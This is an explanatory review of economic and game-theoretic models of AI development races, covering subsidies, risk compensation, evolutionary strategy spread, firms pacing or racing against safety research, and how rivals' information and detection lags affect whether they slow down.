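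Applying this result requires an estimate of θ, for which Jensen and colleagues offer little evidence. They mention research in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew. They also note that θ could be low or even negative where customers insist on safety, as buyers of self-driving cars do.

A small subsidy for one developer may reduce safety, because the developer may use the extra compute to try to win. But a large enough subsidy makes it practically impossible for rivals to compete, so the developer can concentrate on safety. In the model, this brings the chance of a safe outcome as close to 100% as the subsidiser likes, but only because the prize is fixed. A company that earns more from every improvement still has a reason to push ahead after its rivals have dropped out.

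The best choice of whom to subsidise depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues consider two developers, one of them twice as productive as the other at raising performance, and a subsidy that halves the price of compute. When θ is moderately high, it is best to subsidise only the more productive developer, because a wider lead reduces the competitive pressure on it. When θ is higher still, it is best to subsidise neither.

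Helping the more cautious developer can make a disaster more likely, since its rival may neglect safety to keep up. If the two differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried one is often safer. Helping the cautious one is reliably better only when its rival believes that safety is far easier to achieve and only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many sets of values, but they acknowledge that they haven't proved them.

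### When safety gains turn into speed

Safety research can have a similar problem. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three co-authors in which a safety breakthrough reaches every company, yet the systems they deploy are as risky as before. The cause is *risk compensation*, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Seat belts and bicycle helmets usually keep part of their benefit despite this effect, but competition between AI companies can cancel the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough, because each company uses the added safety to build more capable systems.

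A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the same result. Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and a breakthrough makes careless development less dangerous. A team that takes precautions x then causes a disaster with probability h(1 − x), where h is the probability with no precautions. In the original model, h = 1.

| Danger with no precautions (h) | Precautions both teams choose | Risk of disaster |
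|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 0 | 30% |

The first improvement raises the risk, because dropping a precaution now does less harm and the teams drop half of them. At h = 50% they have dropped them all, and the risk is back where it started. Every further improvement reduces the risk, because the teams have nothing left to drop. Modeling Cooperation describes a similar limit, a "performance boundary" beyond which companies find more performance prohibitively costly. It concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the boundary. It considers a rise in total risk highly unlikely in practice, because that result requires restrictive assumptions.

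A breakthrough's effect also depends on whether it makes precautions faster or makes skimping on them less dangerous. Suppose precautions slow a team down half as much as before, but skimping is as dangerous as ever. Skimping then gains a team only half as much speed, and both teams in the example choose total safety. So the model gives a reason to make tests and safeguards faster, and a reason for caution about methods that mainly make skimping less dangerous.

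### Strategies that spread by imitation

The teams in these models calculate their best choice. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that teams copy strategies that have worked for others. This is the approach of evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies become more common in a population.

In their model, finishing the race takes W rounds of safe work. In each round, a safe team pays a cost c, while an unsafe team pays nothing and moves v times as fast. Teams share a market benefit b in each round, in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize B. A team that is unsafe throughout loses everything with probability p. Each team follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or *conditionally safe*, which means starting safe and then copying what the rival did in the previous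 round. Teams usually copy the strategies of more successful teams, but occasionally try one at random.

When supremacy is near, the prize outweighs all earlier income. Count the whole prize as worth 1 per round in a safe race. Two safe teams get 1/2 each. Two unsafe teams finish v times as fast, so each gets (1 − p)v/2 per round. When an unsafe team meets a safe one, it gets (1 − p)v and the safe team gets nothing. Two thresholds follow:

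- Teams earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe when p > 1 − 1/v.
- Safety spreads more easily than its opposite when it earns more against an even mix of the two, so that 1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)v + (1 − p)v/2, or p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between them, unsafe development takes over even though all the teams would earn more by being safe. In Han and colleagues' simulation, the population played the always-unsafe strategy 81% of the time with p at 75%, and almost never with p at 90%. The range widens with more competitors, and with five teams in each race the upper threshold rises to 94%. Conditional safety doesn't help here, because a single safe round gives an unsafe rival a lead that decides the race.

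When supremacy is distant, income from each round matters most, and a conditionally safe team loses little in the first round. With b = 4, c = 1, v = 1.5 and no monitoring, when p is above 50%, teams earn more if all are safe. Unconditional safety spreads more easily than unsafe development only when p is above 64%. For conditional safety, Han and colleagues' formula puts this threshold at 25%, which is too low because the formula applies the risk of disaster to the always-unsafe team but not to the conditional team, even after the conditional team has turned unsafe in response. If both bear the risk, the threshold is 50%, so conditional safety still does better than unconditional safety without monitoring, but by a smaller margin.

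### Where regulation helps and where it is excessive

For a race that will end soon, the model supports regulation when the risk is in a middle range, between 33% and 78% in the example. Above that range, teams come to act safely on their own. Below it, Han and colleagues regard enforced safety as over-regulation, because the benefit of extra speed outweighs the risk.

In a distant race, teams can make the opposite mistake, choosing safety when they would all earn more by being unsafe. Suppose inspectors or rivals have a 50% chance in each round of exposing an unsafe team, which then earns nothing in that round. With the other values as before, unconditional safety spreads more easily than unsafe development at any level of p, even though teams would earn more if all were unsafe when p is below 33%. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races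 in Heterogeneous Settings* that regulators should encourage innovation in such cases.

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) conclude that one rule for all AI races would give poor results, and that the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate. Regulators would have to judge how soon a race will end, and experts disagree about that. Taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but only taxes can hold back innovation too much, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary of a 2021 paper by Han and others.

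All these conclusions about over-regulation are based only on what the teams earn. A disaster wipes out the careless team's winnings, but harm to the public is not counted. If a disaster in the near race also did harm to everyone else worth nine times the prize, the lower threshold would fall from 33% to about 3%, and most of the range in which regulation seemed excessive would disappear. The original threshold may be reasonable for a faulty consumer product, but it is far too high for the kind of catastrophe Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

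Cimpeanu and colleagues find less need for regulation when a few teams compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe development then becomes rarer, and a regulator may be able to influence all the teams through a small number of them. Arranging teams in a regular grid, where each has the same number of rivals, makes almost no difference. Frontier AI, where a handful of companies all compete with one another, looks more like the original model than like the unequal networks, so this result is more reassuring about the wider AI industry than about its leaders.

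### What a single choice leaves out

In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts object that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot adapt their strategies as the race goes on. Each team chooses a safety level only once, as do the developers in Jensen and colleagues' model. In both models, developers cannot pause, respond to what a rival does, or discover partway through that the technology is more dangerous than expected. Real competitors react to the state of the race, and so did human participants in an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

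The evolutionary model has many rounds, and its conditional teams react, but only by a fixed rule. Teams learn by comparing results and copying the more successful ones, which takes many races. There may be only one race to AGI, and if a disaster ended it for everyone, no team would be left to learn from the mistake.

These omissions can change the result. In the two-team example, a team that cuts its safety level from total safety to 0.82 raises its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.54, as long as its rival remains at total safety. If the rival matches the cut before the race is decided, both expect only 0.41. A team that foresees this may decide to stay safe, which a model with one simultaneous choice cannot show. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every date, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances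 at a steady rate, so each firm can take its rival's response into account.

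## Modelling whether developers race or slow down over time

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms choose speeds from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so pausing doesn't reduce it. The *frontier* is the leading firm's capability. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

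A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's capability at rate β. With α = 2 and β = 1, profit grows at rate 2 if the firm races while its rival pauses, shrinks at rate 1 if it pauses while its rival races, and grows at rate 1 if both race. Development costs nothing, so danger is the only reason to slow down. Each firm sees the other's progress immediately, so a firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival doesn't slow down too.

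### When racing pays and when pacing holds

Suppose the two firms are level with each other and with safety research. If both pace, they advance at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β), and there is no danger. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face a hazard λ, which for now is constant. An income that starts at 1 and grows at rate q is worth 1/(r − q) at discount rate r, and a hazard works like extra discounting. The two courses are therefore worth:

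both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β))

both race: 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

Racing is worth more than pacing when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth from racing. No promise or threat can then make the firms pace forever. A firm that races sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race, and a slower rival only adds to its profits. It can get at least the value of a joint race whatever its rival does, and has no reason to accept less.

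If λ is above a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, a firm would slow down even if its rival never did. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of its rival and exactly level with safety research, and the rival always races. By slowing to g, the firm escapes the danger until the rival catches up, but its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α. The rival races either way, so the firm recovers none of this loss through β. When λ exceeds the loss, the firm does better by slowing down, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

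Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria, much as in a stag hunt. The distance between the cutoffs, (1 − g)β, is the profit growth a firm gains from its rival's restraint.

The table uses α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, with each firm's profit starting at 1.

| Safety speed g | Cutoffs | Hazard λ | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.408 | 0.400 | Racing only |
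| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.408 | 0.455 | Pacing, but not perpetual racing |

With a hazard of 0.45, faster safety research is enough to turn a race that nothing could stop into one that firms have their own reasons to avoid. Racing is equally dangerous in the first and last rows, but firms give up less growth by pacing in the last row because they can advance at 0.8 instead of 0.5. Like the companies in the risk compensation model, they turn every gain in safety into capability, but here the risk stays at zero.

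Fudenberg and Koh prove the result for strategies that depend only on where the firms and safety research stand now. "Racing only" in the table means that racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. In the last row, racing in every situation is not an equilibrium because a leader would sometimes slow down, but this doesn't prove that firms always end up pacing.

Even when the risk in this model is low, firms that race forever are certain to meet disaster eventually. The model's unit of time is arbitrary. If it is 30 years, the discount rate in the table is 10% a year, and a hazard of 0.45 is 1.5% a year. At that hazard, disaster comes after 67 years on average. Firms race anyway because profits that far away are worth almost nothing to them today.

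If the hazard grows as the frontier moves further ahead of safety, the modeller can replace λ with the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. The same cutoffs then apply. Patience now matters because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers late in a race. With a constant hazard, both cutoffs approach zero as g approaches 1. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to the distance from safety, racing remains an equilibrium at low enough risk even when g is close to 1, because racing firms then move away from safety so slowly that they face little danger.

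### A leader that slows down alone

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard rises in proportion to how far capability exceeds safety, g is 0.5 and the effective hazard is 0.9, so both racing and pacing are equilibria. The other values are those in the table. The leader's capability is 0.20, equal to the level of safety research, and its rival's is 0.10. For the leader, racing immediately is worth 0.3448 times its current profit.

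If the leader paces instead, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then the leader is safe and its profit stays flat, because its own progress adds exactly as much as the rival's takes away. This period is worth 0.150. If the rival keeps racing after it catches up, the leader has to race too, and the time after that is worth 0.189 today. The total is 0.3396, so slowing down lowers the leader's value by about 1.5%.

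If both firms pace once they are level, the later period is worth 0.220 and the total is 0.370, about 7% more than racing immediately. The leader should slow down if it thinks its rival has more than a 17% chance of pacing. This threshold is far lower than the 47% in the earlier stag hunt because this leader risks only a small lead and can race again as soon as it sees that it was wrong.

The follower races until it has caught up, even in the pacing equilibrium. It adds no danger while it is behind, and if it slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer for it to catch up and might decide not to wait at all. The follower's racing therefore doesn't mean that it has rejected restraint.

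### How the threat of a future race can sustain pacing

The *grim trigger* strategy from the repeated prisoner's dilemma can also work here. Both firms pace until one breaks away, and then both race for ever. In the middle row of the table, pacing is worth 0.400 and the joint race that follows a breakaway is worth 0.370, so a firm loses by breaking away. The threat to race is credible because racing is each firm's best response to a rival that always races.

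Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each firm values joint pacing at least as much as joint racing. The condition is less strict than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because rivals respond at once, so a defector gains no head start. If rivals detect the defection only after a lag, the defector does gain a head start, and pacing is harder to sustain.

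Under a grim trigger, one mistake ends restraint for good, which hurts the firm that carries out the threat as well as the one that broke away. After a small breach, both firms would usually do better to start pacing again. The pacing strategy described above allows this, because the leader waits while the other firm catches up, and then both resume pacing.

Below the lower cutoff, no threat can sustain permanent pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms also discount the future heavily enough, two firms that start level with safety race for ever in every equilibrium, even if their strategies can depend on everything that has happened. For α = 2 and β = 1, the proof requires the discount rate and effective hazard to add up to more than 5. They add up to 3.45 in the first row of the table, so the proof doesn't rule out partial or temporary restraint there.

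Fudenberg and Koh show that when firms are patient enough that r + λ is below α, and the hazard is between the two cutoffs, there is an equilibrium in which both firms do better than they would by pacing. The firms take turns developing and accept some danger in return for higher profits. So two firms that cooperate perfectly well may still choose a risky path.

### When the frontier is already too far ahead

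Firms that have overtaken safety research will pause for it to catch up only if the wait is short, because while they wait they give up growth and remain exposed to danger. With g = 0.8 and a hazard of 0.45, two firms that are level with each other pause if safety can catch up within about 0.096 units of time, or just under three years if a unit is 30 years. If the wait is longer, they race, even though pacing would have been an equilibrium had they started level with safety. If the hazard is raised to 1.5, or 5% a year, they will wait up to 8.6 years.

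Restraint can therefore become impossible even if the technology, the profits and the speed of safety research stay the same. If firms race for too long, they reach a point where neither wants to accept the losses from pausing. To predict what two firms will do, the modeller needs to specify both the cutoffs and how far behind safety research is when the game begins.

### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never start again. Once both have stopped, the danger is gone and they keep earning from what they have built.

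If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, Fudenberg and Koh can place the final frontier between two points. The lower point is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never advanced at all. The upper point is where a firm would stop if it always assumed its rival would stay at its present capability. Such a firm overestimates its profits, because its rival is still advancing and will take some of them, so it stops only when the hazard outweighs this inflated estimate.

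Neither firm goes past the upper point, because each can end the race there. If one stops, the other faces a rival that really is frozen and has no reason to continue. Both know this, so each prefers to stop. The monopolist's stopping point is a minimum because the last firm still developing has at least as much to gain from continuing as a monopolist would. This assumes that a more capable rival never reduces the percentage by which a firm's own progress raises its profit.

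The two points can be close together. In an example where firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and capability lowers their costs, the final frontier is between 0.511 and 0.588. With a constant hazard of 0.5, the chance of disaster is between 23% and 25%.

They are much further apart in Fudenberg and Koh's example of a contest, where each firm wins a share of a prize and a lead brings a larger share. The prize's value to a firm grows at 0.3 with its own capability, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at 0.4 as the frontier advances. When shares are moderately sensitive to a lead, their formulas give a frontier between 1.9 and 3.5 and a chance of disaster between 44% and 78%. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this case, both firms go to 3.5. Two firms that could bind themselves to a common stopping point would choose 1.0, with a 22% chance of disaster.

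The firms can't settle at 1.0 because if one stopped there, the other would gain by continuing, and the first could not respond. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms could resume development, the threat of resuming could support an earlier stop. The ability to resume could also sustain a race beyond the upper point, since a firm could no longer convince its rival that the race was over by stopping.

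### Risk from having a capability and risk from advancing it

The two models also differ in what they treat as dangerous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a frontier that is ahead of safety remains dangerous even if nobody is developing anything, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* only further development is dangerous. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains the distinction in terms that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in 2014. A *state risk*, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as the world remains vulnerable. A *step risk*, or transition risk, comes from a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI.

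The difference affects whether slowing down helps. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use a hazard that can depend on the level of technology, the speed of its development, or both. The table applies their approach to an advance of ten levels of technology. In every row, the hazard is 1% a year when technology advances one level a year.

| Source of the danger | One level a year | Two levels a year | Stop for good at the start |
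|---|---|---|---|
| Being at each level | 9.5% | 4.9% | Disaster is certain in the end |
| Taking each step, at any speed | 9.5% | 9.5% | No further danger |
| Taking each step, with more danger if hurried | 9.5% | 18.1% | No further danger |

If the danger comes from being at a particular level of technology, moving faster means spending less time there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that staying forever at any risky level makes catastrophe certain. In their example, returning the world to 1924 might lower the hazard at first, but the world would have to go through its nuclear standoffs again. If the danger comes instead from each step forward, stopping is safest, but slowing down may not reduce the risk at all, because the world still takes every step eventually.

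Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that growth makes societies richer and so more willing to pay for safety. The hazard may then rise at first and later fall, as pollution does in some models of economic development. In one of their simulations, a ten-year leap forward raises the chance of long-run survival, which is about 65%, by roughly 0.7 percentage points. This small gain assumes that the government sets safety policy optimally. In a newer version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high.

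Their result applies when everything that affects the risk speeds up together, so it is not necessarily a case against pacing. They give a counterexample in which protective policies and tools improve on their own schedule, and the hazard is capability divided by the square of the time elapsed, counted from 1. If capability grows with the square root of time, the chance of surviving for ever is about 14%. If it grows in proportion to time, the chance is zero. Safety research in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also advances at its own speed, so racing there adds danger without bringing the solution sooner. Pacing also differs from stagnation, because the frontier keeps moving at speed g.

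Changing the type of risk can reverse a model's prediction. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version of *Racing to Ruin* in which danger persists after both firms stop. A firm can then no longer escape the danger it has already created, so its only reason to stop is to avoid adding more. In the contest above, the two firms stopped at 3.5 or earlier, but with the same numbers and a persistent hazard, the firm that treats its rival as frozen never stops. Adding the same amount to the hazard at every level gives firms even less reason to stop, because firms that expect disaster anyway have less to lose. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. It doesn't arise in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms that pause can count on safety research to catch up, and a higher hazard favours pacing.

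Modellers therefore have to decide which dangers a pause would end. If the main danger is an accident while training a more capable system, a pause removes it. If the danger comes from systems already in use, or from stolen copies of them, a pause only gives people more time, and its value depends on how they use that time.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Both models have two equal firms. If the firms differ, whether pacing can last depends on the one with more to gain from racing. Suppose one firm has α = 3 instead of 2, with the other values as in the middle row of the first table. Its lower cutoff is 1.0, above the hazard of 0.7, so it races even though its rival would rather pace. Fudenberg and Koh say that their argument for an upper limit on the frontier extends to any number of firms, but the limit can change as firms are added. If five equal firms shared the prize in the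 contest by the same rule, the limit would rise from 3.5 to 4.3, and the chance of disaster at the limit would rise from 78% to 89%.

The danger in both models depends only on the leader. If a second firm close behind also added to the danger, Fudenberg and Koh suspect that stopping first could backfire, because it would make development safer for the rival, which might then continue for longer.

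The model also assumes that firms know the hazard exactly and agree on it. If the lower cutoff is 0.5, a firm that believes the hazard is 0.3 races, even if the true hazard is 0.7. Shared uncertainty also favours racing. Suppose both firms think the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 1.4. The average is 0.7, but racing is worth 0.397, the same as with a known hazard of 0.52, because racing firms make large profits if the hazard turns out to be 0 and can lose at most the value of their business. This calculation assumes that they race for ever. Racing might be worth even more to a firm that could race for a while, learn more and then slow down.

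In the model, pacing carries no risk. If it carried some, the lower cutoff would apply to the difference between the two hazards. With a hazard of 0.7 when racing and 0.3 when pacing, the difference would be 0.4, below the cutoff of 0.5, so the firms would race. Anyone who argues that firms will pace in their own interest therefore needs to show that pacing is much safer than racing, which is harder than showing that racing is dangerous.

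*Cooperating against Catastrophe* takes the speed of safety research, g, as given, so the model can't show how much firms would spend on it. The payoffs suggest they would spend too little. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the value of pacing from 0.400 to 0.455 for each firm, or by about 0.11 for the two together, so a firm that pays for the improvement alone gets only half the benefit. Safety research may also need access to the most capable systems. If a pause halved the speed of the research, firms that were ahead of safety would have to wait twice as long for it to catch up, and some that would have paused would race instead.

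The model assumes that firms ignore losses to everyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms would pace more readily if they cared about those losses. Suppose, in the constant-hazard case, that the harm to everyone else is m times the value of a firm that is pacing. A firm that counted this harm as its own would prefer joint racing to joint pacing only at a hazard below (1 − g)(α − β)/(1 + m). With g = 0.5 and m = 9, counting the harm lowers the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.05. At hazards between 0.05 and 0.5, firms that consider only their profits prefer to race together, but they would prefer to pace if they counted the full harm.

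## Modelling what rivals can see of each other

Pacing works in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* partly because each firm sees immediately when the other speeds up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. These results involve different kinds of knowledge. A player may know its own capability, its rival's capability, what its rival is doing now, or what its rival intends. If it knows the capabilities, it can judge whether cutting corners is likely to win the race. A player that can see what its rival is doing can hold back as long as its rival does too, which is impossible in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams choose only once.

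### Knowing who is ahead

The risks given earlier for Armstrong and colleagues' model apply when teams have no information about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for private information, where each team knows only its own capability, and for public information, where each team knows every team's capability.

With private information, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with e = 1, this is x/2. If μ = 1, the most capable team possible chooses 0.5, the same level every team chooses with no information, and weaker teams choose less. A weak team expects to lose, so its precautions would rarely protect a win and it gives up little by dropping them.

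With public information, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, again up to 1. Suppose e = 1 and the lead is 0.3. If the leader chose 0.4, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.1. That would be worth nearly 0.1 to the follower, while losing is worth nothing. So the leader chooses 0.3, where the follower could win only by taking no precautions. The leader therefore takes more precautions when its lead is larger, and almost none when it is barely ahead.

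| Two teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 4, e = 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

When capability matters much more than skimping on safety (μ = 4), private information is safer than public information. With private information, a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ². With public information, a reckless winner is likely whenever the teams are close in capability, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ. When μ and enmity are both low, public information is safer.

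Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know in that last case and to keep it secret when capability or enmity is high, though they warn that secrecy can hinder trust. Companies that test their models constantly can hardly be ignorant of their own capability, so the useful comparison today is between private and public information.

### When luck also decides the race

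In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states compete, and a state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, as before. Its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−m × its lead in performance)),

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m = 1, 65% when m = 6 and over 99% when m = 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the limit in which m is infinite.

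The effect is easiest to see when two states are equally capable and both know it. Given the model's payoffs, each chooses a safety level of 2/(me), capped at 1. With e = 1, they choose total safety if m is 2 or less, 0.5 if m is 4, and 0.2 if m is 10. In a fully decisive race, they take no precautions. A close race is therefore dangerous only if a small advantage is likely to settle it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that having no information is always at least as safe as having private information. Whether public information is safer than private depends on m. In their example with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer when m is below 6, and private information is safer above that. As luck becomes more important (as m falls), closely matched states that can see each other soon no longer benefit from cutting corners. With private information, the winner usually has a comfortable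 lead already, so a little more luck hardly changes anyone's choice.

Public information is therefore worse than private only when small leads decide the race, enmity is high and capability matters enough. The difference can also be negligible. For a fully decisive race with the values in this example, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 49.5% whether information is public or private.

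To apply this to AI, a modeller has to judge how high m is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is the next version of an existing one, and low when nobody knows which approach will work. A race to scale up known methods would then be more decisive than a search for new ones. Decisiveness can also rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and physicists were keeping their results secret.

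The historical evidence for the effects of information is weaker. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show how private information can cause a race. Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. According to the model, a leader that discovers such a large lead should compete less, but the United States kept building and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 fits the model better. It showed the United States that its rival was slightly ahead, and the government sped up its delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later. Neither case shows how much safety the states gave up, which is what the model is about.

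As Khrushchev's boasts suggest, a state that wants its rival to give up has reason to exaggerate its capability. A state that fears a reaction has reason to hide its capability. Announcements therefore don't make private information public unless others can check them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that, whatever the states know, races become more dangerous when the loser's precautions affect the risk as well as the winner's. The loser's precautions could matter if both states run hazardous tests during the race. If the states have no information, the race is fully decisive, and μ and e both equal 1, each state chooses a safety level of 0.5 when only the winner's precautions count. When both states' precautions count equally, each chooses 0.25, because its own precautions now give it only half as much protection if it wins.

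### How long a breach can stay hidden

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also has a version in which firms can't see each other's current work. A firm releases each advance a fixed time L after making it. Until its release, the advance is hidden from the rival and brings neither profit nor danger. The firms still rely on a grim trigger, but each can respond only to what it has seen.

A firm that secretly starts racing is found out when it releases its first faster model. The rival then starts racing too, but its own faster models take another L to reach the market. By that time the firm that broke away has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps. Counting time s from that first release, and with a constant hazard λ, breaking away is worth

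B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−(r + λ − α + βg)s) ds + exp(β(1 − g)L) × ∫_L^∞ exp(−(r + λ − α + β)s) ds.

The first integral covers the period in which the rival's released models still advance at the pacing speed. The second covers the race that follows, with profits raised by the lead. If k = r + λ − α + βg, and R = 1/(r + λ − α + β) is the value of a race that both start together, this simplifies to

B(L) = 1/k − (1/k − R) × exp(−kL).

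With no lag, breaking away is worth R, the same as a joint race. Its value rises with L. Pacing is worth P = 1/(r − g(α − β)), so between the two hazard cutoffs described earlier, pacing is an equilibrium only if L is no longer than L*, the lag at which B(L*) = P:

L* = (1/k) × ln[(1/k − R)/(1/k − P)].

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, and P = 0.4. At a hazard of 0.9, k is 2.4 and R is 0.345, so L* = ln(0.0718/0.0167)/2.4, or about 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, k is 2.1, R is 0.385 and L* is only about 0.09.

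These lags are in arbitrary units of time, so the modeller has to choose a unit length that makes the other rates plausible. With the 30-year unit used earlier, firms discount at 10% a year and joint racing raises profits by about 3% a year. With a three-year unit, the same numbers mean that firms are very impatient, discounting at 100% a year, and that joint racing raises profits by about 33% a year.

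| Hazard per unit | L* in units | L* if a unit is 30 years | L* if a unit is 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 2.6 years | 3 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 5.9 years | 7 months |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 18 years | 22 months |

If six months pass before a rival sees a new model, the lowest hazard at which firms can sustain pacing rises from 0.50 to only 0.52 with a 30-year unit, but to about 0.67 with a three-year unit. With the three-year unit, revealing new capabilities after one month instead of six would lower it to 0.53. Faster disclosure therefore does much more to sustain pacing in an industry where a few months' lead brings large profits and firms care little about later years.

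The detection lag matters only in the middle region. Whatever the lag, firms can't sustain pacing at a hazard below 0.5 and can always sustain it at 1.0 or above. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag, so firms may still race even when quick detection makes pacing possible.

### Trusting a rival to stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and its rival finds out only after a random delay. Fudenberg and Koh also make each firm unsure whether its rival is rational or what they call a "crazy type" that never stops. Trust, in this model, is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. A firm convinced that the technology was harmless might also behave like the crazy type.

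The paper's main example uses r = 0.1, a hazard of 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. These values break the paper's stated condition that r exceed α − β, but the payoffs remain finite because the hazard exceeds α. If a unit of time is a year, firms discount at 10% a year and a year of racing has a 63% chance of ending in disaster. Stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current profit, racing for ever is worth 1.18 times, and stopping while the rival races for ever is worth 0.74 times.

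If the firms fully trust each other, they need little transparency. Stopping first is better than racing forever if the rival takes at most 15 years, on average, to notice. Each firm would still prefer to stop second, so both may keep racing for a while, but the delay shrinks as detection gets faster.

When the firms trust each other less, either both can stop on an agreed date or one can stop first and wait for the other to notice and follow. The table gives a firm's expected payoff from each option when it thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational.

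| Average detection lag | Stop on the agreed date | Keep racing until it sees that the rival stopped | Stop first | Both race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a four-year detection lag, a firm does better by keeping the agreed date (1.51 against 1.42), because waiting for proof would mean years of danger. With a one-year lag, proof comes soon enough that each firm would rather wait for it (1.65 against 1.51), so the agreement fails. A firm also does worse by stopping first (1.07 against 1.18), so neither firm stops. With a six-month lag, agreed dates still fail, but a rational rival would follow so quickly that a firm gains by stopping first (1.20 against 1.18). At this level of trust, faster detection makes early stopping impossible once the average lag falls below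 2.3 years, and possible again once it falls below about seven months.

Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three zones, whose boundaries depend on the lag. With a four-year lag in this example, they are as follows:

- Low trust, below about 7%: neither firm ever stops, in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- Intermediate trust, from about 7% to 30%: both stopping at once and racing for ever are equilibria.
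- High trust, above about 30%: stopping at once is still an equilibrium, and two rational firms are unlikely to race for ever in any equilibrium if trust is well above the boundary. The chance is at most 19% when trust is 50%, and about 1% when trust is 80%.

This guarantee is weak close to the boundary of the high zone. With the six-month lag in the table, detection is fast enough to restore an equilibrium in which one firm stops first, but two rational firms could still race for ever with a probability of up to 90%.

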